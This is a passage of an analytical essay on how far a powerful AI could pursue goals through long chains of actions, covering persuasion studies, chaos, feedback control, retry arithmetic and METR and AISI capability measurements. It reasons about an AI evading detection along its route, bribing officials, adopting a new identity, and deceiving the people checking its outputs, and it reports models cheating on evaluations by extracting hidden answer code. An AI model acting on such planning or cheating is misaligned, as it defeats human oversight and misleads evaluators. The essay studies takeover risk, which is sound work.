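These effects were mostly short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation. This fading would seriously weaken a route that needs lasting loyalty, but it hardly matters if the next link is somebody clicking "approve" a minute later. The stakes were also low and the participants had agreed to talk, so persuading an official to break the rules would presumably be much harder.

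### Does persuasion need prediction?

Heninger and Johnson argue on their AI Impacts page that chaos makes people harder to manipulate than some writers suppose. A superintelligence might try to simulate a person's brain, test many messages on the simulation, and send whichever worked best. But networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Predictions further ahead would have to rely on statistics and rules of thumb. They accept that these often work, because some brain activity isn't chaotic and some chaotic activity has predictable averages.

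This is a good argument against the boxed AI's remark, which has to make one particular person speak in one particular tone, but it has little force against the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The AI systems didn't simulate anyone. They supplied a lot of information, responded to what people wrote, and succeeded on average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. Nobody could have relied on persuading any particular participant, but some routes to an objective don't require that.

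Suppose one person in a hundred would agree to a strange but harmless-looking request. A system that asks 300 people has a 95% chance that at least one agrees, even if it can't predict who. But nearly 300 people will have seen the request and refused, and any of them might report it. An optimiser that needs one particular official can't improve its odds by asking more people, though it also avoids the risk of being reported by hundreds of them.

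Heninger and Johnson also think that the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low. The experiments show that expert humans had not reached it in text conversations. But an AI limited to human length and speed did no better than a coached debater, as one would expect if the arguments themselves had little room for improvement. The models in the experiments were older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results are weak evidence about stronger systems.

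Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have far more influence. In the version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI publishes, he says that people understand human minds poorly, and he cites hypnosis and optical illusions as examples of how oddly minds can behave. He compares us to somebody in the thirteenth century who looks at plans for an air conditioner and cannot tell why the air comes out cold. The experiments do not rule this out, but unknown weaknesses in human minds are not needed to explain their results.

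### Checking an output before acting on it

Yudkowsky argues in the same list that people cannot determine by inspecting a powerful system's output whether its consequences will be good, because its effects depend on a world they only partly understand. Taken literally, this is also true of a letter from an honest colleague. His more important claim is that no output powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI systems is simple enough for people to check first.

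Some outputs are easy to check even when they are hard to produce. If a number is the product of two large primes, finding them may take an enormous search, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Only one pair of primes passes, so if all of a system's answers go through this check, its only choice is whether to give the right answer, which is one bit. A check reduces the outputs that can get through from all those the system could send to those that would pass.

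Many different designs would often pass the same tests. Suppose 1,000 designs for a drug pass every available test, and one of them has a harmful effect that the tests don't measure. A designer who picks at random will choose the harmful one 0.1% of the time. An optimiser that aims for the harm and knows which design causes it will choose that design every time. The tests leave the optimiser about ten bits of freedom, enough to pick any one of the 1,000 designs. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore strongest for a system that is trying to deceive its inspectors, and tests that are good enough for honest designers may be far too weak for such a system.

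Unaided readers can miss even simple falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. The researchers checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web, but the participants had only a few minutes and a chat window. Better tools would have caught many of the falsehoods, but a message containing only true claims can also lead somebody to do something harmful.

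Yudkowsky argues that if people could foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. This doesn't follow for outputs that people can verify without understanding them. A simple program can check a formal proof that no human could follow, and people can then keep the verdict and delete the proof. But few of the things people want from a powerful system can be checked this way. They can test a business plan or a new organism only by trying it, and some of the consequences may take years to appear. For such outputs, they have to trust the system's objective or act in steps small enough to undo.

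## How uncertainty grows along a chain and how feedback limits it

An output that passes every check still has to get through the rest of the route, and any link can fail. If each of n links works with probability p, independently of the others, the whole route works with probability

p^n.

If each link works with probability p = 0.99, a ten-link route works about 90% of the time, a hundred-link route about 37% of the time, and a thousand-link route about once in 23,000 attempts. For a thousand-link route to work 90% of the time, each link could fail at most once in about 9,500 attempts. Realistic values of p for AI systems have to be measured, but at any plausible value, a long enough route will probably fail.

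The formula depends heavily on the links being independent, meaning that knowing whether one link worked doesn't help predict whether the others will. Suppose a system plans a hundred-link route through a company. There is a 90% chance that its model of the company is correct, in which case every link works, and a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case each link works only 90% of the time. The average link still works 99% of the time, but the whole route works about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if the links were independent. Extending the route to a thousand links makes almost no difference.

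Dependence between links can also lower the chance of success. If every request makes the staff a little more suspicious, the hundredth is much less likely to succeed than the first. Knowing only that each link works 99% of the time is therefore not enough to usefully estimate whether a hundred-link route will succeed. Its chance of success would be 99% if the links always failed together, and zero if exactly one link failed on every attempt, with each link equally likely to be the one that fails.

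### Information along a chain

A link can also work and still blur what passes through it. Information theory measures this with mutual information, which *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. Suppose a system's choice of message X affects an outcome Z only through a reader's reaction Y. Then

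I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that the outcome can't depend on the system's choice more closely than the reader's reaction did. Further links can preserve or reduce the system's influence, but they can't increase it. If a system sends a five-bit message and then stops, at most five bits of information about its choice reach the hundredth link, however clever the people in between are.

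Suppose people standing in a line pass on a yes or a no, and each gets it wrong 1% of the time. The first link carries 0.92 bits of the one bit sent. After ten links 0.56 bits are left, and after a hundred only 0.013. The last person then hears the right answer 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

Even a short remark can have a large effect, and the inequality doesn't limit its size. But if the effect also depends on hundreds of things the speaker doesn't know, the speaker can't select it by choosing what to say.

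The inequality applies only while all of the system's influence passes through each link in turn. If the first person in the line walks to the far end and repeats the answer, the mistakes in between no longer matter. A system with continued access to the world can likewise check a later link and send it a new message directly.

### Twelve bounces

Chaos is especially damaging to an open-loop plan because it makes small errors grow exponentially. On their AI Impacts page, Heninger and Johnson compare tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Almost anybody can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and computers play chess far better than people do, but no player, however intelligent, can plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces. Heninger has worked out why for a simplified pinball machine.

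The machine has three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them have a length L of 5 cm. Suppose the ball is off its intended line by a tiny distance d when it reaches the first disc. Because the disc is round, the ball meets a surface whose angle differs from the expected one by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the ball leaves at least 2d/R off course. By the time it reaches the next disc, it is off its line by at least

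(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Each further collision multiplies the error by at least five. If the player could place the ball to within 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, the error would be at least 5 mm after eleven collisions and 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

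The number of collisions before an error d grows to some size D is

N = log(D/d) / log 5.

Measuring the ball's starting position more precisely helps little, because the number of collisions we can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A thousandfold improvement adds about four collisions. A millionfold improvement, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because anyone who knows exactly where the ball started can trace its path with a ruler and compass.

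How much this matters to a plan depends on how fast errors grow relative to the plan's length. Movements deep in the Earth's mantle might be chaotic too, but Heninger and Johnson doubt that errors in predicting them would grow much in less than 100,000 years. Errors that grow so slowly would not interfere with a ten-year plan.

### The weather

Weather forecasts fail much sooner. According to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a simulation does worse after ten days than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Meteorologists usually put the ultimate limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later work with better models moved the limit only modestly. One 2019 estimate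 was that cutting starting errors to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to find the starting conditions from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, would have made its best forecast. These starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts, GraphCast's predictions remained useful for 27.5 days and still showed some skill at 33 days.

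This result supports the claim that good starting conditions for forecasts exist, but it leaves the reach claim open. The method finds those conditions only by looking at the later weather, and nobody yet knows how to find them in time to make a forecast. Part of the improvement comes from starting conditions that cancel out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. GraphCast also ran on a coarse grid, so the finding covers only large weather systems.

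Even a forecast that reached 33 days ahead would be little help to a plan that needed a storm next spring. In a separate test, Vonich and Hakim made tiny changes to GraphCast's starting conditions and found that the differences eventually doubled about once a day. At that rate, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about ten days.

### Plans that avoid unpredictable links

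An optimiser can choose a plan that avoids the discs. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players avoid them. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. The limit on predicting bounces therefore does not limit the score. Someone who cared only about the score could also open the cabinet, move the ball with a magnet, or pay a better player.

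The pinball formula extends roughly to mixed chains. If link i multiplies the error by k_i, the error at the end is about

d × k_1 × k_2 × … × k_n.

A bounce has a k of about five, so two bounces multiply an error by about 25. A following link with a k of 0.04 would bring the error back to its original size. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a k near zero, because it ends up in the same place wherever it starts. The final error depends on the product of the k values, so a very long chain can stay predictable if enough of its links shrink errors. Many links in human affairs do, because somebody corrects mistakes, as a postal worker does by deciphering bad handwriting.

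However, a link that removes errors can also remove influence. The marble's final position is easy to predict, but a planner can't change it by choosing where to drop the marble. A planner needs links that preserve one chosen difference and discard the rest. An order form, for example, passes on the part number but not the buyer's spelling or mood. Computers restore each bit's voltage to the level for 0 or 1, so small errors don't accumulate over billions of steps. For the same reason, a plan that works through contracts and software can stay reliable over far more steps than one that depends on tone of voice.

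A planner can also rely on averages. Nobody can predict in January whether it will rain in Manchester on 14 March, but a plan that needs one wet day in March is fairly safe. This works only while the averages are stable. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between patterns, which makes even their averages hard to forecast.

They also suggest that any intelligent being has a reason to reduce the chaos around it, because plans are easier to make in a predictable world. City planners, for example, already try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. If this is right, reducing chaos belongs with acquiring money and computing power on the list of subgoals that serve almost any objective. A capable optimiser might try to make its surroundings more predictable before attempting anything ambitious.

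### Does the argument prove too much?

Some critics object that an argument from chaos would also rule out human planning. If plans need predictions, and chaotic systems are common and can't be predicted for long, then people shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they plan weddings and moon landings. To apply to a superintelligence but not to people, the argument needs another premise, presumably that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world and only noise is left. That premise would be hard to defend, and it would imply that human science will soon stop making progress.

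This is a good reply to anyone who infers from chaos that AI can't become much better than people at achieving its goals. Heninger and Johnson don't draw that conclusion. They accept that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman conclude, partly from unpredictability, that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson doubt this.

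The objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that greater intelligence won't make a plan work if the plan needs one particular result from a chaotic link and the planner can't intervene afterwards. The tone-of-voice story describes such a plan, and the argument from chaos seems to me decisive for plans of this kind.

Feedback makes it possible to perform consistently well without predicting what will happen, contrary to what Heninger concludes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting who will open a window, because it measures the temperature and responds. The same method can work on chaotic systems.

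### Steering a chaotic system

A system that is sensitive to small changes is hard to predict, but small changes can also be used to steer it. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can turn chaotic motion into any of a large number of repeating motions. These motions are already present in the system but are unstable, so the system comes close to one, follows it for a while and drifts away. A controller waits until the system is close to the desired motion, then corrects the drift while it is still small. It can learn to do this from measurements, without knowing the system's equations in advance.

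A single equation is enough to show how this works. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and calculate the next one as

r × x × (1 − x).

With r at 4, the sequence jumps about chaotically, but a sequence that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there. One that starts at 0.751 goes to 0.748 and then 0.754. The error roughly doubles at each step, so after nine or ten steps the value could be almost anywhere. A controller that measures 0.751 can bring x back to 0.75 by raising r about 0.3%, to 4.011, for a single step. The sequence then stays at 0.75 with r back at 4.

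The controller may have to wait before it can start, though. The uncontrolled sequence comes within 0.001 of 0.75 on about one step in 680. A controller that can make corrections ten times as large can start whenever the sequence comes within 0.01, which happens on about one step in 68.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried something similar with a three-variable model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. A plot of the model's path looks like a butterfly. The system circles in one wing and switches to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing.

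1. Their controller received noisy measurements of the system every eight time steps.
2. It used them to run three slightly different forecasts, each about 300 steps long.
3. If any forecast showed a switch to the other wing, the controller nudged the system on each of the next seven steps. It based the nudges on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

Using nudges of less than 4% of the typical measurement error, the controller kept the system in the chosen wing for all 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 trials. That is more than 26 times as long as its longest forecast.

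With feedback, the controller didn't have to predict as far ahead, but it still needed good predictions. Random nudges didn't work, and neither did nudges based on forecasts that covered fewer than about two and a half circuits of the butterfly. The size of the nudges also mattered. Only 2 of 40 trials succeeded when Miyoshi and Sun made the nudges less than half as large, and 21 succeeded when they made them ten times as large.

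Longer forecasts can partly make up for weaker nudges. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that smaller nudges were sufficient in the same Lorenz model when forecasts were longer, because an early nudge has more time to grow. Shorter forecasts could also work, but only with larger nudges.

Researchers have since controlled somewhat richer models. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small nudges to prevent extreme events in a larger system that the controller could observe only partly. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) added seasons and random noise, and applied a new correction at every time step. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) used a machine-learned controller to bring a mildly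 chaotic system close to its original behaviour after a parameter change had disturbed it.

All of these systems are simulations with at most a few dozen variables, and nothing in them resists control. They refute the general claim that chaos prevents steering, but they don't show that the same method would work on a parliament, since nobody has equations for a parliament and its members may notice the nudges.

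### What one retry is worth

Feedback has an equally large effect on links that simply work or fail. Suppose an optimiser can tell when a link has failed and can try it once more. At 0.99 per attempt, the link now fails only if both attempts fail, so its reliability is

1 − 0.01² = 0.9999.

Over a thousand links, this gives a 90% chance of success instead of 0.004%. On average, the optimiser makes about ten retries along the whole route, which adds about 1% to the number of attempts, and it also has to check each link.

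The checks have to come early enough. If an optimiser could check a thousand-link route only at the end, and had to start again after each failure, it would need about 23,000 complete runs on average to succeed.

They also have to be reliable. The table assumes one retry for each failure that the optimiser notices.

| Failures noticed | Success over 100 links | Success over 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|
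| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

An optimiser that detects nine in ten failures does nearly as well over a hundred links as one that detects them all, but over a thousand links the undetected failures eliminate most of its chance of success. Undetected failures are common when people are involved, because someone who has decided not to cooperate may still send a friendly reply.

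Retrying also helps only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If half of all retries fail because the original problem remains, the thousand-link route succeeds only 0.7% of the time, even if the optimiser notices every failure. For example, a rejected request repeated word for word is likely to be rejected again for the same reason. An optimiser does better to change its approach, and for that it needs to know why the link failed.

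### How much a controller has to observe

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on how much feedback can add. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is roughly the number of bits it takes, on average, to say which state a system is in. Controlling a system means reducing its entropy, because a controlled system has fewer states that it might be in. Their bound is

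ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that a controller could achieve without observing the system, and ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves when it does observe it. I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system's state X. Each bit of information can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction in entropy. This is because observing the system removes I(X; C) bits of uncertainty, and the controller must then deal with the remaining uncertainty as if it couldn't observe the system.

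Wentworth's lamp with two switches reaches this limit exactly, because seeing the hidden switch provides one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy.

A chaotic system keeps producing new uncertainty, so its controller has to keep gathering information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to the equation I used above to illustrate chaos control. They show that an open-loop controller cannot hold x in place if every available setting leaves the system chaotic. A closed-loop controller has to gather at least as many bits per step as the chaos adds, which is one bit when the error doubles at each step.

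In pinball, the error grows fivefold at each collision, which adds about 2.3 bits of uncertainty. To keep the ball within 1 cm of its planned path for a hundred collisions open-loop, with no corrections along the way, a player would have to know its starting position to within about 10^-72 metres. That is impossible to measure, since even an atom is about 10^-10 metres wide. A player who could see the ball before every collision and put it back on course would need to know its position only to within 2 mm each time. Both players need about 232 bits beyond what it takes to locate the ball to within 1 cm, but feedback lets the second player collect them in a hundred easy measurements.

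The bound is consistent with the password channel, where a 50-bit secret let a million bits through, because of how ΔH_open is defined. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper on the same theorem, defines it as the most that an open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be the one the controller sends. For a password channel, ΔH_open is therefore already about a million bits, so the theorem allows a short secret to make an enormous difference. The limit of one bit for one bit is informative about weather and pinball, but much less so about systems where short secrets control access.

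### The price of feedback

Closed-loop steering needs lasting access to the process, both to observe it and to act on it. A real pinball player can watch the ball bounce between the discs but can't touch it there, so watching doesn't help. Control also ends soon after access is lost. If the last correction in the r = 4 example leaves an error of 0.001, the sequence is unpredictable again within about ten steps. A factory may keep running after the system that planned it loses its connection, because the staff correct their own mistakes, but a scheme that depends on constant small adjustments will fail.

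Feedback also takes time. The controller has to measure, decide and act before the error grows too large. For systems that move too fast for this, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due. This gives the controller more time, but it needs better measurements because the error keeps growing until the correction is made. A pinball player who had to plan three collisions further ahead would need to know the ball's position to within 0.016 mm instead of 2 mm. When the links are people, the usual problem is slow replies. If an optimiser waits a day to confirm each link, a thousand-link route takes nearly three years.

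Feedback may also reduce the amount of activity that other people can see. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025), a controller weakened a simulated cyclone by removing water vapour from the air near the sea, mostly about 250 km from the storm's centre. It had only imperfect one-hour forecasts, so it chose new places to intervene every hour for 72 hours. Moving its target could let it work on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas earlier research on cooling the ocean had found that 100,000 might be necessary.

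The interventions were still enormous, each equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25% to 50%. The controller also relied on measurements of wind, temperature and humidity throughout the storm, and it failed when restricted to the smallest areas. The researchers don't claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone, and nobody could do it secretly.

For an AI system that depends on staying unnoticed, this visibility can do more harm than the failures that checking and retrying repair. If each link of a thousand-link route carries a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody notices and cuts the system off, the system has a 37% chance of keeping its access to the end. With perfect checks and one retry per link, its chance of success then falls from 90% to 33%. That is still thousands of times better than working open-loop, so a system with a long route would usually accept the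 risk. But if people doubled the chance of noticing it at each link, its chance of success would fall to about 12%.

Finally, some steps allow only one attempt. A rocket that explodes on launch can't be launched again, and a failed bribe warns the official. Mythos 5 considered a new identity after the public challenge to its code, presumably because the old one had become useless. If fifty of the thousand links allow only one attempt and the rest allow one retry, the route's chance of success falls from 90% to 55%. Allowing a second retry on the other 950 would raise that chance only to 60%, while improving the reliability of the fifty from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise it to about 86%. An optimiser with good feedback should therefore devote most of its preparation to the steps it can't repeat, or look for a route that has fewer of them.

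## How long a chain of steps AI systems can complete

How far an AI system can get along a route depends partly on how often it fails at its own share of the work. The best-known measurements come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times to estimate each AI system's time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

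### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI system then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

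1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

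Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The interval around the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones available. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer.

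In May METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

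Cheating complicates the measurement. METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, and says the horizon depends heavily on how it treats those attempts. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR has good reason not to count this as ordinary success, because it wants to know whether the model can do the work. For the reach claim, though, a successful cheat is evidence of ability, since the model found a route to the score that the designers hadn't intended.

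### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. A longer task has more steps that could end the attempt. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

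2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, as for a radioactive atom. Solving for the length at which the chance of success is p gives

h × log(1/p) / log 2.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do five-hour tasks 80% of the time, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Under this model, the 99% horizon takes about six doublings to reach today's 50% horizon. That is three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019 onwards, and 22 months if they double every 3.6 months.

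The figures for Claude Mythos Preview don't fit this model well. Its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, whereas the model predicts about a third. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, which is still below the model's prediction. Kwa and colleagues had already found a similar gap in other AI systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

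The table compares Ord's model with a curve of the type METR uses. That curve passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, which makes β about 0.84.

| Length of task for a person | Success with a constant chance of failure | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 3.1 hours | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 13% |

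An agent that follows METR's curve is less reliable on short tasks but far more likely to complete a very long one. At 160 hours, the two predictions differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The last two rows go beyond what METR's suite could measure when it tested Mythos, so they illustrate how much the two models' predictions differ and are not estimates for Mythos.

### Do agents become safer bets as they go?

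One explanation for the slower decline is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord concluded this in 2026 and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. If he is right, a system that completed the first few steps of a long chain would probably complete the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on one kind of task and 100 hours on another, and the two kinds are equally common. Its chance of failing per minute stays constant during any task. Across both kinds, it completes 74% of two-hour tasks, 44% of twenty-hour tasks and 43% of twenty-two-hour tasks. Increasing task length from zero to two hours lowers the success rate by 26 percentage points, but increasing it from twenty to twenty-two hours lowers it by less than one, because at those lengths nearly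 all the successes come from the easier kind.

Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with β at most 1 could be a mixture of this sort, and that β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Mythos meets this condition with either figure for its 80% horizon, if its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. The same curve is also compatible with a chance of failure that rises during each task.

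Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate these possibilities. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as in one attempt at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, because it has as many opportunities to fail. If both short attempts succeed more often than this, the chance of failure apparently rises during a task. Zhao found that pattern for all five leading models in METR's original data, using attempts from different batches. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

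Ord's original model assumes a constant chance of failure throughout a task. Under that assumption, the task length at which an agent succeeds on all of four attempts half the time should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, so agents repeat their successes more often than the model predicts.

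This may reflect the tasks more than the agents. As Zhao acknowledges, human time could be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI system, so that the same agent can complete some eight-hour tasks easily and others not at all. GPT-5's results by thirds suggest this is at least part of the explanation. If so, an optimiser that can choose its route would do best to look for one made up of work it is good at, even if that route is longer. It would also need to know which work that is, because a plan with one impossible step always fails.

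### Thirty-two steps in a simulated network

AISI has tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, these results would imply success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step.

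With only ten attempts, chance could have strongly affected the results. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, or a per-step reliability between 91.9% and 98.7%. For 6 in 10, the per-step range is 95.9% to 99.6%. These ranges overlap, so the later version may not have been much better. The assumption that all steps are equally reliable is also doubtful. Thirty-one perfect steps and one that works three times in ten would also produce the April result, and then doubling the number of easy steps would not change the success rate.

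The figures also include steps that the agent completed only after some commands had failed, so 96.3% is the reliability after retries. Newer systems are probably more reliable, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened network, but a result from a different network can't be converted into a figure for this one.

### Errors that breed further errors

Tests of complete tasks measure planning, knowledge and execution together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by giving language models a task that needed no planning. Each model had a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn it received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families that could do a single turn almost perfectly still lost accuracy over many turns, and the larger ones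 stayed accurate for longer.

The researchers then edited the record of a model's earlier turns to contain different proportions of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made in later turns. Larger models were also affected. This violates the assumption that errors are independent, because one error makes the next more likely, and an agent that keeps a long record of its work may keep reading its own bad examples.

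Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect. They could also execute far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 430. Addition is much easier to get right than negotiation, but the experiment shows that mistakes don't have to accumulate just because a task is long.

Another way to stop a bad record from causing more errors is to discard it. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move, and showed it the current position and the previous move but not the rest of the history. The system collected answers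 until one led the others by a set number of votes, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

The arithmetic of voting explains how a fairly unreliable model can do this. If each answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers agree with each other, and the system waits for a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

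1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each answer is 99% likely to be correct and the required lead is three, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the system solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99% and requires just over four answers per move on average. With only one answer per move, the system would have essentially no chance of solving the puzzle.

Voting works only if the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. If the model prefers the same wrong move more than half the time, requiring a larger lead makes the mistake more certain. The system also depended on people to divide the puzzle into moves and give the model a rule for choosing each one. Nobody has such a rule for getting a factory built, and an agent can't test a step like signing a supplier's contract before committing to it. The experiment shows that a chain of a million steps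 is not too long in itself. Its method should also work for calculations and some software, where a system can divide the work into small steps and test each one first.

### Systematic and incoherent failures

If an agent fails over a long task, its mistakes may all push in the same direction or they may scatter. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running models repeatedly on the same problems and dividing their error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes. They define incoherence as

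variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 0 and a model answers 3 every time, its incoherence is 0. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average answer is right and its incoherence is 1.

The tests included difficult science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, and the models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size was mixed, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

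This counts against the argument to some extent, because a long route works only if the system's actions keep serving the same end. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the total error shrinks. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a newer one has 0.5 and 1.5. Incoherence has risen from 40% to 75%, yet the newer model is both closer to the target on average and more consistent. A model whose failures are highly incoherent can also have many coherent successes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working towards the same mistaken end for days, so agents can already pursue one end for much longer than a single test question takes.

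### Outside the test suites

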